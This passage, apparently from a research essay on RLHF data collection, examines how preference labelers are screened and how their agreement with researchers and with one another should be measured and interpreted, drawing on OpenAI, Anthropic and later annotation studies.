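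However, selection can produce the same result without any teaching. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four countries, and in each country one in ten already judges sensitive text much as the researchers do. A test of agreement could pick out those 40 people. The team would look diverse in a survey and would agree with the researchers from the first day, even though most people in all four countries would have judged differently. The 2021 study of individual labelers found wide variation within groups, which makes this quite plausible. Most of the survey respondents were also young and university-educated, which might matter more than their nationality.

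The order of events also favors selection, at least for the screening scores. OpenAI trained labelers and answered their questions only after choosing them, so neither the training nor the answers could have helped candidates pass the test. The written instructions could have helped, but for the rankings candidates had to judge "overall quality", which leaves plenty of room for taste. Ghafouri and colleagues found that choosing which labelers to keep can by itself change the labels considerably, although they removed people for contradicting themselves, not for disagreeing with researchers.

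The survey can't show which of the two explanations is right. Fewer than half of the roughly 40 contractors answered it, and it didn't cover the candidates OpenAI turned away. OpenAI also hired some labelers without screening them, but Ouyang and colleagues report how often those labelers agreed with one another, not with the researchers.

Better records could distinguish the effect of training labelers from the effect of selecting them. If developers tested every candidate before and after training, using different items each time, the effect of training would appear as a rise in the same people's agreement with researchers, and the effect of selection as a gap between the candidates hired and those rejected. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues published the cutoffs but not the candidates' scores. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* recommends that researchers release each labeler's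 labels and a summary of the labelers' demographics, which would let outsiders check at least the people who were hired. But *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which proposes a way to model each labeler separately, warns that identifying the people who differ most from the majority could make it easier to exclude them.

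## The view that labelers' own judgments should stand

An agreement test can reject people who disagree with the researchers for good reasons. Developers can avoid this by not using such a test, as Anthropic did in 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they wanted to evaluate training techniques, "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They mostly let labelers interpret both words as they saw fit.

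### How Anthropic chose its labelers

Each labeler chatted with the model and asked for help with any task that could be done in text. At every turn the model offered two responses, and the labeler picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, labelers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The labeler judging an answer had therefore also asked the question. A labeler who wants a letter to her landlord knows what the letter is for, while a researcher reading the conversation later has to guess. This advantage is smaller when labelers make up requests because they are paid to.

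The researchers recruited American workers on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assessed how sophisticated and varied the conversations were from the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who produced about 80 percent of the data. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers. They then added workers from Upwork, whom they vetted about as lightly, which brought the regular group to around 30. They banned only a few people, for very poor work.

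Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make their dataset as useful, for the effort involved, as a smaller, more carefully checked one. In a crowd, independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If 11 labelers each have a 60 percent chance of picking the better answer, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. But Anthropic's labelers each had a different conversation, so they didn't vote on the same items. Their mistakes could cancel out only when the reward model learned from similar choices by different people. The crowd was also small, and of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and 20 had at least a college degree.

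The researchers also had a practical reason for their policy. A gold set requires everyone to label the same items, which is hard to arrange when labelers create the items themselves. When Bai and colleagues had labelers review one another's conversations, they found that it was harder to choose between responses in more sophisticated conversations. Labelers who often raised difficult topics therefore tended to get lower agreement scores, and a cutoff based on those scores would have favored people who asked easy questions. The researchers expected to find better quality checks in the future, so their policy was not purely a matter of principle.

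The researchers chose labelers whose writing they liked, posted suggestions in a Slack channel, and wrote longer instructions with sample answers marked as good or terrible. Coyne, who classes the study under the evidence role, thinks the Slack discussions of hard cases diluted the labelers' judgments with the researchers' own, though perhaps unavoidably.

### The 63 percent figure

The researchers later compared their choices with the labelers' on about 320 comparisons and found average agreement of about 63 percent. Labelers would reach this rate if they truly matched the researchers on about a quarter of the items and matched them by chance on half of the rest. The researchers had left out comparisons in which the labeler expressed only the weakest preference, so pairs that labelers saw as nearly tied can't easily explain the low rate. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative,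 because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. With only 320 items, chance could also have moved the figure by about five points in either direction.

Bai and colleagues called this agreement "poor" compared with OpenAI's studies. That is a fair comparison of the numbers, but an agreement rate is symmetrical, so it doesn't show whether the labelers or the researchers judged worse. Bai and colleagues also list agreement among "direct measures of label quality", but agreement with researchers can measure quality only if the researchers' answers are the right ones. Under the policy in their introduction, a labeler who chose differently might have understood "helpful" differently, and the rate would then show only how far the two interpretations diverged.

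The comparison with OpenAI is also uneven. OpenAI had trained its summarization labelers to match its researchers and had screened its InstructGPT labelers for agreement. Anthropic had done neither, so one would expect a lower rate of agreement even if its labelers were just as careful.

It would help to know how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with one another. Bai and colleagues don't give that rate in their discussion of the results or in the caption of their agreement chart. If two researchers agreed only 65 percent of the time, a labeler who agreed with a researcher 63 percent of the time would be doing almost as well as another researcher. If the researchers agreed 85 percent of the time, the labelers would have been judging carelessly or by a different standard.

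### Disagreement as information

Crowd-labeling researchers defended disagreement among labelers years before developers used RLHF to train assistants. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) attacked the assumption that every item has one correct label. They worked with sentences that people had to interpret, and argued that labels from a whole crowd show "the range of reasonable interpretations." A sentence is probably clear if ten out of ten people read it the same way, but if they split six to four, a gold label or a majority vote hides the sentence's ambiguity.

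*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) presents CrowdTruth, a procedure based on this argument and meant as an alternative to both majority votes and expert labels. Disagreement can come from an unclear item, badly chosen label options or a careless worker, so the procedure scores items, label options and workers separately. Researchers can then identify and discard poor workers' labels while treating the remaining disagreement as information.

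Aroyo and Welty went further, claiming that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement. This is hard to accept for much of what an assistant tells people, since whether a web address works doesn't depend on what people think. But their case for recording disagreement doesn't require this claim, because people can reasonably differ over which of two accurate answers is better.

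Zhang, Wang and colleagues later examined how much disagreement over preferences is of this kind. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), they studied the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been published only with combined labels. The publishers of one, HelpSteer2, had also removed the items with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as disputed when labelers preferred different responses, unless all of them had only slight preferences or saw a tie. By this measure, labelers disputed 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, where three to five did.

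The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and looked for causes. A pair could have several, so the percentages overlap. These are some of the most common:

| Cause of the dispute | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A 356-word and a 53-word answer on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two ways of laying out a comparison of hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
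| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | A false claim about a mathematical algorithm | 14% | 24% |

In most of these disputes, a researcher would have no mistake to correct. A gold label on the necklace question would only show whether the researcher likes long answers. The percentages are approximate because Zhang and colleagues judged the causes themselves, and their chance-corrected agreement was only moderate, at about 0.6.

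Some disagreement also follows patterns that chance wouldn't produce. For *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of judgments about harm, 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts. Their education and past experience of toxic content helped explain who disagreed about which prompts, and models predicted the ratings better when they accounted for the individual rater. The researchers had looked for prompts that people would disagree about, so the dataset doesn't show how common such disagreement is. Munir and colleagues object that researchers still treat disagreement as technical noise.

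A split vote is harder to interpret than these findings suggest. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per comparison. They kept the instructions vague to encourage personal interpretations. The two students made the same choice 59 percent of the time and opposite choices 19 percent of the time; in the rest, one of them had no preference. Because the students had the option of choosing neither response, the 59 percent isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 63 percent.

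At another time, the same students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. Only about 25 percent of the most disputed items were the same both times, whereas most should have been the same if the disagreement came from the items themselves. The preferences implied by each student's ratings matched that student's direct choices only 60 percent of the time, counting "no preference" as a choice. Some of this instability is expected with only two students per item, but it still suggests that a disputed label can reflect how the researchers asked the question as well as what people value.

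### What reward models learn from disputed items

Even if developers let labelers' judgments stand, the reward model may not reflect the labelers' disagreements. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a reward model should give two responses similar scores when people are split over which is better. They trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs left out of training.

A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how helpful people would find a response. When labelers had agreed on which response was better, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. On disputed pairs, the gap was still 1.22 points. It was 1.34 on pairs where some labelers strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. When most labelers had called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86.

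Training a model to produce high-scoring answers would therefore push it toward one side of a dispute nearly as hard as toward an answer everyone preferred. Training on each person's label instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem, because a standard reward model still gives each response a single score.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones on a measure of how well a model separates disputed pairs from agreed ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So a developer who wants to preserve labelers' disagreements has to change the reward model as well as the hiring policy.

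### Broken links

Anthropic's labelers also made choices that look like plain mistakes. Bai and colleagues report that the labelers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. In the longer instructions for the helpfulness task, Anthropic had warned them that the assistant couldn't use the internet and very often made up websites, and had asked them to check specific claims. An invented link doesn't serve any plausible idea of helpfulness, so these choices are hard to defend as a difference of values.

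There are more ordinary explanations. Some labelers may not have read the longer instructions, which were on a separate page. MTurk workers were paid by the task, and Bai and colleagues note that this encouraged quicker conversations. OpenAI also suspected haste in 2019, when its labelers preferred copied sentences.

Taking a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most labelers share. If each of 11 labelers has only a 40 percent chance of choosing correctly when one response contains an impressive but false link, the majority will be right about 25 percent of the time. Checking for disagreement can also miss the problem, because all the labelers may approve of the same bad link.

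This is the best argument for some outside check, and a gold set that included broken links would have exposed the problem. But anyone can find a broken link by clicking on it, whether or not they share the researchers' tastes. Developers could correct labels where the facts are clear and leave alone those that depend on length or tone. Many cases will be harder to sort, since labelers may agree that a response contains an error but disagree about how much it matters.

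### Answers made up on the spot

A further objection is that many labels may not express a judgment worth protecting. Ghafouri and colleagues separate genuine preferences from three other kinds of answers, which they illustrate with people who scored the same exchange differently on different occasions:

- *Non-attitudes*, where the person has no preference but answers anyway. One person rated a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
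- *Constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. A neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" got 87 and 54 from the same person.
- *Measurement artifacts*, where the person misreads or misunderstands the task. A reply that merely repeated the user's message got 47 and 1.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 57 percent as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't show that most labels are made up. A fairer indication comes from three pairs of *PluriHarms* prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 71 percent of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17 percent they were more than 30 points apart.

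The appendix to Ghafouri and colleagues' paper suggests that filtering out inconsistent labelers flips fewer harm verdicts than the headline figure of 18.6 percent. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five labelers and compared the majority verdicts. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of labelers reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, those counts are 11 and 7 percent of the total. The two counts together come to 18.7 percent, which may be the source of the headline figure, though the researchers don't explain how they calculated it. The 13-point shift they report is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

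Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It treats labelers as consistent if their ratings of prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, vary less than a random selection of their ratings. Someone who rates everything about self-harm as very harmful will therefore look consistent, while someone who distinguishes a question about prevention from a request for instructions may look inconsistent, even if she is judging more carefully. The study found that the more consistent labelers rated content as more harmful, and judging by topic could be part of the reason. It leaves open whether filtering by this measure would produce a better reward model.

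None of this makes researchers' labels a better standard. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even sophisticated people may have no stable opinion on a question they haven't considered before, and a researcher has no more basis than anyone else for scoring a reply to "Hello". They recommend testing whether labelers agree with themselves. In the cheapest version, each labeler sees 5 to 8 percent of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

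This check doesn't need a gold set, and a labeler can pass it while disagreeing with the researchers on every item. It won't detect a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developers meant "informative". Under Anthropic's policy, she would have been free to interpret the word that way.

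## How often researchers agree with one another

The meaning of a rate like Anthropic's 63 percent depends on how often researchers agree with one another. If they often disagree, labelers have no single standard to meet, however good the guideline is. OpenAI's researchers measured their own agreement in 2019 and 2020, and both times they chose different outputs on a large share of items.

### The 2019 measurement

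Ziegler and colleagues checked agreement on two tasks. In the sentiment task, people read an excerpt from a book and chose the most positive and happy of four continuations. The instructions told them to consider the moods of the characters and narrator, and never to choose a continuation with sexually explicit or offensive content. In the TL;DR task, they chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post.

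During data collection, 5 percent of the items each received answers from five different labelers. The researchers sampled 100 of these items, all with outputs from the language model before preference training, and two researchers labeled each one.

| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
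| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The ± figures are probably standard errors, because a rate near 60 percent measured on 100 items has a standard error of about five points. The true rate lies within one standard error of the measured rate about two-thirds of the time.

In the main text of the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues write that they agreed with labelers 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on TL;DR, but the table gives these as the rates between two labelers. A survey by Kaufmann and colleagues repeats the main text's figures as researcher–labeler agreement. The table is more likely to be right, because an uncertainty of only two points requires around 600 comparisons, and labelers had answered far more shared items than the researchers had. According to the table, researchers and labelers agreed more on sentiment than on summaries, the reverse of what the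 main text implies.

Ziegler and colleagues explain why researchers who wanted the same thing often chose different summaries. Each summary tends to have some flaw, so a person choosing the best of four must decide which flaws matter most, and many outputs were also similar. They write that consistent labeling was difficult for honest labelers, "including the authors!" The team routinely labeled outputs to check its models, but felt uneasy about publishing the results and reported only one such check, on accuracy.

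They also suggest a less ambiguous task, in which people describe a problem with a summary instead of choosing the best summary. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each has found a real one.

### The 2020 measurement

Stiennon and colleagues showed people two summaries at a time, which raised the chance level to 50 percent. They left out comparisons in which either person had no preference. Their main figures come from pairs in which both summaries were written by the same model, trained to imitate human-written summaries, because they had labeled this kind of pair most. On these pairs, researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time. The table shows these and the other rates they reported, with standard errors where they gave them.

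| Comparisons | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the imitation model | Two researchers | 73 ± 4% |
| Pairs from the imitation model | A labeler and a researcher | 77 ± 2% |
| Reward model's training data | A labeler and a researcher | 73 ± 3% |
| Reward model's training data | Two labelers | 72% |
| Main evaluation of the models | A labeler and a researcher | 73 ± 3% |
| Main evaluation of the models | Two labelers | 73 ± 2% |
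| Hardest pairs | Two researchers | About 65% |
| Easiest pairs | Two researchers | About 80% |
| Pairs the researchers had discussed | Two researchers | About 95% |

Each of the hardest pairs contained two summaries from the same preference-trained model, sampled with added randomness. The easiest pairs compared a human-written summary with one from the imitation model. Labelers' agreement with researchers varied similarly, from about 65 percent for the least skilled labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the most skilled on the easiest.

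The researchers had written the instructions, so they had access to the intended standard. Either the standard didn't settle which option was better in these pairs, or the researchers applied it inconsistently.

### Correcting for chance

The raw rates make it look as though OpenAI's researchers agreed much more in 2020 than in 2019. But in 2019 they chose among four outputs and in 2020 between two. If A is the agreement rate and c is the chance level, chance-corrected agreement is

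(A − c) / (1 − c)

For the 2019 researchers, this gives (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.49 on sentiment and 0.48 on TL;DR. For the 2020 researchers, it gives (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. After adjusting for the number of options, the researchers agreed at about the same rate in both years.

Agreement between labelers and researchers changed far more, from corrected figures of 0.25 on sentiment and 0.17 on TL;DR in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020. This fits the team's account of its new training procedure. The comparison is still rough, because choosing the best of four may be harder in ways the formula doesn't capture, and leaving out pairs without a preference probably raised the 2020 rates.

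The formula also assumes that people who guess are equally likely to choose any option. When one answer is much more common than the others, people agree by chance more often. In *SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), two science education researchers scored lessons against a rubric and agreed 60.6 percent of the time on their first attempt. That is almost the same as the OpenAI researchers' 61 percent on TL;DR, but the two *SciEval* researchers' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.227. Given how often each of them used each score, they would have matched about half the time by chance.

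An extreme case comes from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use what they remember about a person's preferences. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 percent of the pairs, but their chance-corrected agreement was 0, because someone who accepted every pair without reading it would have matched the second annotator just as often.

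Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. The 2020 researchers' 65 percent agreement on the hardest pairs becomes 0.30, and their 80 percent agreement on the easiest becomes 0.60, so the same people can look twice as consistent on easier items. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect among experts who compared research reports by AI systems. Their agreement was low across six systems, several of them close in quality, and substantially higher when they compared only a strong, a middling and a weak system.

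Agreement rates also depend on the question asked and how ties are treated. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student labelers agreed 70 percent of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86 percent on which was more harmless. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house labelers with outside ones on 209 pairs and found that agreement rose to 77 percent after excluding verdicts of "same quality". Two agreement rates are therefore comparable only if they cover the same items and count ties the same way.

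### A test for a shared target

When labelers disagree with researchers, they may be trying to reach the same answer and making mistakes, or trying to reach a different one. The published agreement rates allow a rough test of which is more likely, using a deliberately simple model. Neither OpenAI paper makes this calculation.

Suppose every item has one answer that both groups are trying to find. A researcher finds it on a share r of the items and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. A labeler finds it on a share l and guesses on the rest. Everyone's guesses are independent. Two researchers both find the answer on a share r × r of the items, and on all the others they match only at the chance level. Their chance-corrected agreement is therefore r². In the same way, two labelers' corrected agreement is l², and that of a researcher and a labeler is r × l. If R is the corrected agreement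 among researchers and L the corrected agreement among labelers, then

predicted corrected agreement between the groups = √(R × L)

To turn this back into an ordinary agreement rate, multiply it by 1 − c and add c. For the 2019 study, the predictions are

- Sentiment: 0.25 + 0.75 × √(0.49 × 0.17) ≈ 47 percent. The researchers measured 44 percent.
- TL;DR: 0.25 + 0.75 × √(0.48 × 0.28) ≈ 52 percent. The researchers measured 38 percent.

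On sentiment, the prediction is well within the margin of error. Labelers matched researchers more often than they matched one another, as one would expect if both groups were aiming at the same answer and labelers missed it more often. On TL;DR, two researchers matched 61 percent of the time and two labelers 46 percent, but a researcher and a labeler matched only 38 percent of the time, so the groups were probably judging summaries by different standards.

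The evidence for this is moderate. If the uncertainties in the three measured rates are independent, the gap between prediction and measurement has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The 14-point gap on TL;DR is about two and a half times that, so it would rarely occur by chance. However, all the rates involving researchers come from a small sample.

The calculation also assumes that items hard for one group are equally hard for the other. In an extreme case, researchers would always find the answer on one half of the items and guess on the other half, while labelers would do the reverse. Each group's corrected agreement would be 0.5, so the predicted agreement between the groups would also be 0.5. The actual corrected agreement between them would be 0, even though both were looking for the same answers. A milder version could occur with Reddit posts if labelers struggled with slang that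 researchers understood easily.

The result also depends on the table being correct. If the main text is right and the table's two rows are swapped, TL;DR passes the test (47 percent predicted, 46 measured) and sentiment fails it (52 predicted, 38 measured).

If labelers and researchers judged TL;DR summaries by different standards, that would fit the copying the researchers later noticed. But a preference for copied openings is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the 100 items came from the model before preference training, when only 1.3 percent of its Reddit summaries began with the same three words as the post. Labelers and researchers may also have disagreed from the start about other things, such as how much a summary should cover.

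The 2020 figures are much more consistent with labelers and researchers having the same target. In the main evaluation of the models, labelers agreed with researchers exactly as often as with one another, as the formula predicts if the two groups were equally reliable. Stiennon and colleagues also combined the labels of three people on some of the training pairs. The majority choice matched the researchers 77 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for single labelers. If labelers' mistakes were independent and everyone had the same target, the rate should have risen to about 78 percent. Much of the labelers' disagreement with researchers therefore seems to have been random, because voting would not have removed a preference that most labelers shared.

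### When labelers match researchers better than researchers match one another

In 2020, researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, while labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time.

The simplest explanation for the gap is sampling error. The combined uncertainty in the two rates is about 4.5 points, slightly more than the gap itself. If the true rates were equal, more than a third of studies this size would show a gap at least as large.

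The gap could also be real. Each researcher may have quirks that colleagues don't share, such as disliking summaries that sound casual or forgiving a missing detail, so two researchers will sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to their common standard. Labelers who receive feedback from several researchers may learn what those researchers have in common, and so agree with each researcher more often than the researchers agree with one another.

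In the simple model, the 2020 rates would mean that a researcher found the shared answer on about 68 percent of items and a labeler on about 80 percent. Two labelers should then agree about 82 percent of the time, but they agreed only 72 or 73 percent of the time on the training data and the main evaluation. Those were different sets of items, so the lower agreement doesn't rule out the explanation, but it makes sampling error more likely.

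Because researchers may have quirks, a labeler's agreement with one of them can also be too high. On the 2020 figures, a labeler who always found the shared answer would match any one researcher only about 84 percent of the time, because the researcher would sometimes miss it. A labeler who matched one researcher 95 percent of the time on similar pairs would probably have learned some of that researcher's quirks. Developers who reward labelers for every extra point of agreement could eventually be rewarding them for learning quirks.

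InstructGPT's screening test had a cutoff of 75 percent. If the researchers agreed with one another only as often as the 2020 team did, the average researcher would score slightly below that cutoff against a colleague's labels. On a test of 100 pairs, someone whose true agreement rate was 73 percent would score at least 75 percent about 37 percent of the time.

This doesn't prove the cutoff was too strict, because the tasks differed. The 2020 researchers compared summaries, while InstructGPT candidates ranked several answers to many kinds of requests. The InstructGPT researchers may also have chosen test items with clear answers or agreed on the correct rankings together. Pooling several researchers' labels makes a test easier for anyone who shares their standard. Based on the 2020 figures, a researcher would match the majority choice of three colleagues about 79 percent of the time, compared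 with 73 percent for a single colleague. A candidate's score therefore depends partly on how many researchers produced the gold labels and whether they discussed them.

Ouyang and colleagues compare their labelers' rates of agreement with that of the 2020 researchers. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time (±1.5 points), which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high given how complex the task was. The held-out labelers, whom OpenAI had hired without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time (±1.3 points). Labelers can evidently reach the 2020 researchers' level of mutual agreement without first passing a test of agreement with researchers, though neither rate measures how often labelers agree with researchers.

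### What discussion changes

The 2020 researchers agreed on about 95 percent of the pairs they had discussed with one another. If these were otherwise typical pairs, discussion settled more than four fifths of the disagreements. The rate alone doesn't show who changed their mind or why, so it isn't enough to conclude that the original disagreements were mostly mistakes, or that researchers have a firm common standard once they take enough care.

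Suppose two researchers disagree about a summary that covers a post well but adds a false detail. If one of them missed the detail, the other can point it out, and the first will probably correct her label. If she saw it and thought the better coverage was worth a small error, she has made no mistake. They might then agree on a rule about how serious an error has to be to outweigh better coverage, or she might give in because her colleague is more senior or more persistent. All three outcomes would count equally toward the 95 percent.

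Kaufmann and colleagues give some reason to expect people to give in. Drawing on research into how people choose with the help of recommender systems, they explain that labelers who exchange information can affect one another's preferences. People may anchor on an answer they have heard, pick up each other's emotional state, or avoid conflict. Labelers can also influence one another indirectly, when they see predictions from a model that has already learned from their colleagues.

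Seeing the expected answer can raise agreement by a similar amount. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, 12 people classified the same 34 messages in three ways. On average, they matched the reference labels 65.4 percent of the time. After they saw the reference labels and revised their answers, the rate rose to 92.3 percent, and the share of messages on which a person matched all three labels rose from 35.3 to 83.8 percent. According to the paper, the later scores measure how people responded to the reference, not whether they would independently give the same labels. The same caution applies to any pair that researchers relabel after hearing a colleague's choice.

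Having people judge new items separately after a discussion helps show whether they learned from it or simply deferred to someone else. Li and colleagues came close to this, but their coders rescored the same items. The two coders initially agreed on only 60.6 percent of scores for 29 lessons. A senior researcher then led two meetings in which they discussed their disagreements, clarified the boundaries between scores, and wrote shared decision rules. When the coders independently scored the same lessons again, their agreement rose to 89.7 percent, and their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.227 to 0.724.

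By then, the coders may have been remembering what they had decided in the meetings. But in the main round of 221 lessons, both coders independently scored 24 lessons and agreed 95 percent of the time, with a corrected figure of 0.858. To the extent that these lessons were new to them, this is much better evidence of a shared standard they could apply without conferring than agreement on items they had already discussed. It still doesn't show where the standard came from, because the coders may have learned the senior researcher's view of the borderline cases. Their task also left less room for taste than choosing between summaries does. They mainly had to trace scores and evidence in published evaluation reports, so they could often settle a disagreement by going back to the text.

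For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, a benchmark that tests how well reward models judge long research reports, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three PhD-level annotators independently rank the reports for each question. The annotators agreed 63 percent of the time at first and about 85 percent after discussion. If they still disagreed, the researchers discarded the item, because each report might have its own advantages and there might be no clear winner. Allowing items to be discarded probably reduces the pressure on annotators to give in. The 63 percent isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, because the annotators ranked sets of two, three or four reports, and chance agreement falls as the sets get larger.

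If researchers discard disputed items and use the rest as a gold set, everyone will look more reliable, because only the items that experts were able to settle remain. *RMB* is stricter and includes in its gold set only pairs on which all three annotators made the same choice. Such a set can show whether a labeler or an AI judge handles clear cases well, but high agreement on it is weak evidence of how well either handles the contested cases that make up much of ordinary preference labeling.

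People can also come to agree by changing their initial judgments. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two annotators who scored the same texts twice for how subjective they were. Their second scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, which was higher than the correlation between either person's first and second scores. The more they had disagreed about a text at first, the more their scores changed. Some of this is expected, because the researchers had deliberately included texts with large initial disagreements. Still, a researcher's settled label may differ from the one she would have given alone, and developers can check for this only if they keep both.

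In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed exactly on 62 percent of items when deciding whether a text expressed stigma. In the next round, a new annotator joined two of the experienced ones, and exact agreement fell to 39 percent. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7 percent of the items, compared with 30.0 and 24.7 percent for the other two, and the newcomer's chance-corrected agreement with each of them was only about 0.1. The newcomer may have been a poor fit for the task, but the experienced annotators may also have relied on a threshold that the guideline didn't make clear. After further discussion, the team revised the guideline.

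## Whether labelers match the guideline or the researchers' taste

A labeler who follows the guideline and one who merely shares the researchers' taste can have exactly the same agreement rate.

Suppose researchers label 100 pairs of answers. Their guideline favors one answer in 60 of the pairs, and they choose that answer every time. In the other 40, the guideline favors neither answer, so the researchers choose by taste, and they tend to prefer cautious answers. Nadia follows the guideline on the 60 pairs and guesses on the 40, so she can expect to match the researchers on 60 + 20 = 80 pairs. Tom ignores the guideline but also likes cautious answers, and he matches the researchers on 36 of the 40 pairs. The researchers had the same preference when they wrote the guideline, so Tom's taste also leads him to the favored answer in 44 of the other 60, which brings his total to 80 as well.

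| Pairs | Nadia follows the guideline | Tom shares the taste |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that the guideline decides | 60 (100%) | 44 (73%) |
| 40 that it leaves open | 20 (50%) | 36 (90%) |
| All 100 | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |

Correcting for chance doesn't help, because both labelers get 0.6. If the guideline decides a share d of the pairs, and a labeler matches the researchers on a share a of those and a share b of the open ones, her agreement rate is

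A = d × a + (1 − d) × b

Researchers who measure only the agreement rate, A, have one equation with two unknowns. If d is 60 percent and A is 80 percent, a could be anywhere from 67 to 100 percent.

By the same formula, a labeler who follows the guideline wherever it decides a pair and guesses on the rest can expect a rate of d + (1 − d)/2. To reach 90 percent, she would need a guideline that decided at least 80 percent of the pairs. If the researchers in the example required 90 percent, Nadia would have to guess right on 30 of the 40 open pairs, which would happen about once in a thousand attempts. They would almost certainly reject her, even though she never went against their guideline. A stricter cutoff therefore gives more of an advantage to labelers who share the researchers' taste.

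### Tests that could tell them apart

The most direct test is to report the first two rows of the table separately. Before any labeling starts, somebody has to sort the pairs into decided and open ones, ideally several people who know the guideline but not the researchers' answers. A hundred pairs would be enough to tell Nadia from Tom, because a guesser's score on 40 open pairs has a standard error of only about 8 points. To detect a smaller difference, such as between labelers who match the researchers on 80 percent and 70 percent of the open pairs, developers would need about 150 open pairs for each labeler.

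Developers could also change the guideline and see whether the labels change with it. The same people would label pairs on which the old and new versions favor different answers, once under each version. Suppose a labeler follows the guideline on a share t of these pairs, guesses on a share u, and follows her own fixed taste on the rest. After the change she will switch her answer on t + u/2 of the pairs, since half of her guesses will come out differently. If she labels similar pairs twice under the same version, she will switch on u/2. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives t. A labeler who switches on 70 percent of pairs after a change and on 10 percent without one is following the guideline on 60 percent, guessing on 20 percent and following her taste on 20 percent.

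This works only if labelers learn of the change from the guideline's text. If a researcher explains it in a chat room, labelers may be picking up the researcher's new answers. They may also give a conspicuous new rule more weight than they would in ordinary work, so developers should make the change without drawing attention to it.

Developers could measure how much labelers learn from contact with researchers by giving the guideline to a qualified group that never meets the researchers. For the tenant's question about her deposit, these might be housing advisers. But they might already share the researchers' taste, so a comparable group should label the same pairs without seeing the guideline. Suppose the group without the guideline matches the researchers on 65 percent of pairs, the group with only the guideline on 80 percent, and the developer's own trained labelers on 94 percent. If the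 three groups are otherwise alike, the guideline adds 15 points and contact adds another 14. Some of those 14 points may come from explanations that the researchers could have written down.

A cheaper option is to make labelers cite the clause they applied, or answer "none". Labelers who answer "none" on most of the open pairs are at least being candid about not using the guideline. But labelers can also choose by taste and then look for a clause to cite, which is easy when a clause is as broad as "be helpful". To check for this, developers could show a second reader the clause and the two answers, without the labeler's choice, and ask which answer the clause favors. If the reader picks the labeler's answer only half the time, as they would by guessing, the citations don't explain the labeler's choices.

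### The unwritten part of the 2020 instructions

OpenAI's 2020 summarization team (Stiennon and colleagues) left part of its standard out of its instructions, telling labelers that they would "pick up" the trade-offs between qualities "through practice and feedback". The team listed six qualities, and any two can conflict, so there are 15 possible trade-offs. The order of the list doesn't show how much more one quality should count than another.

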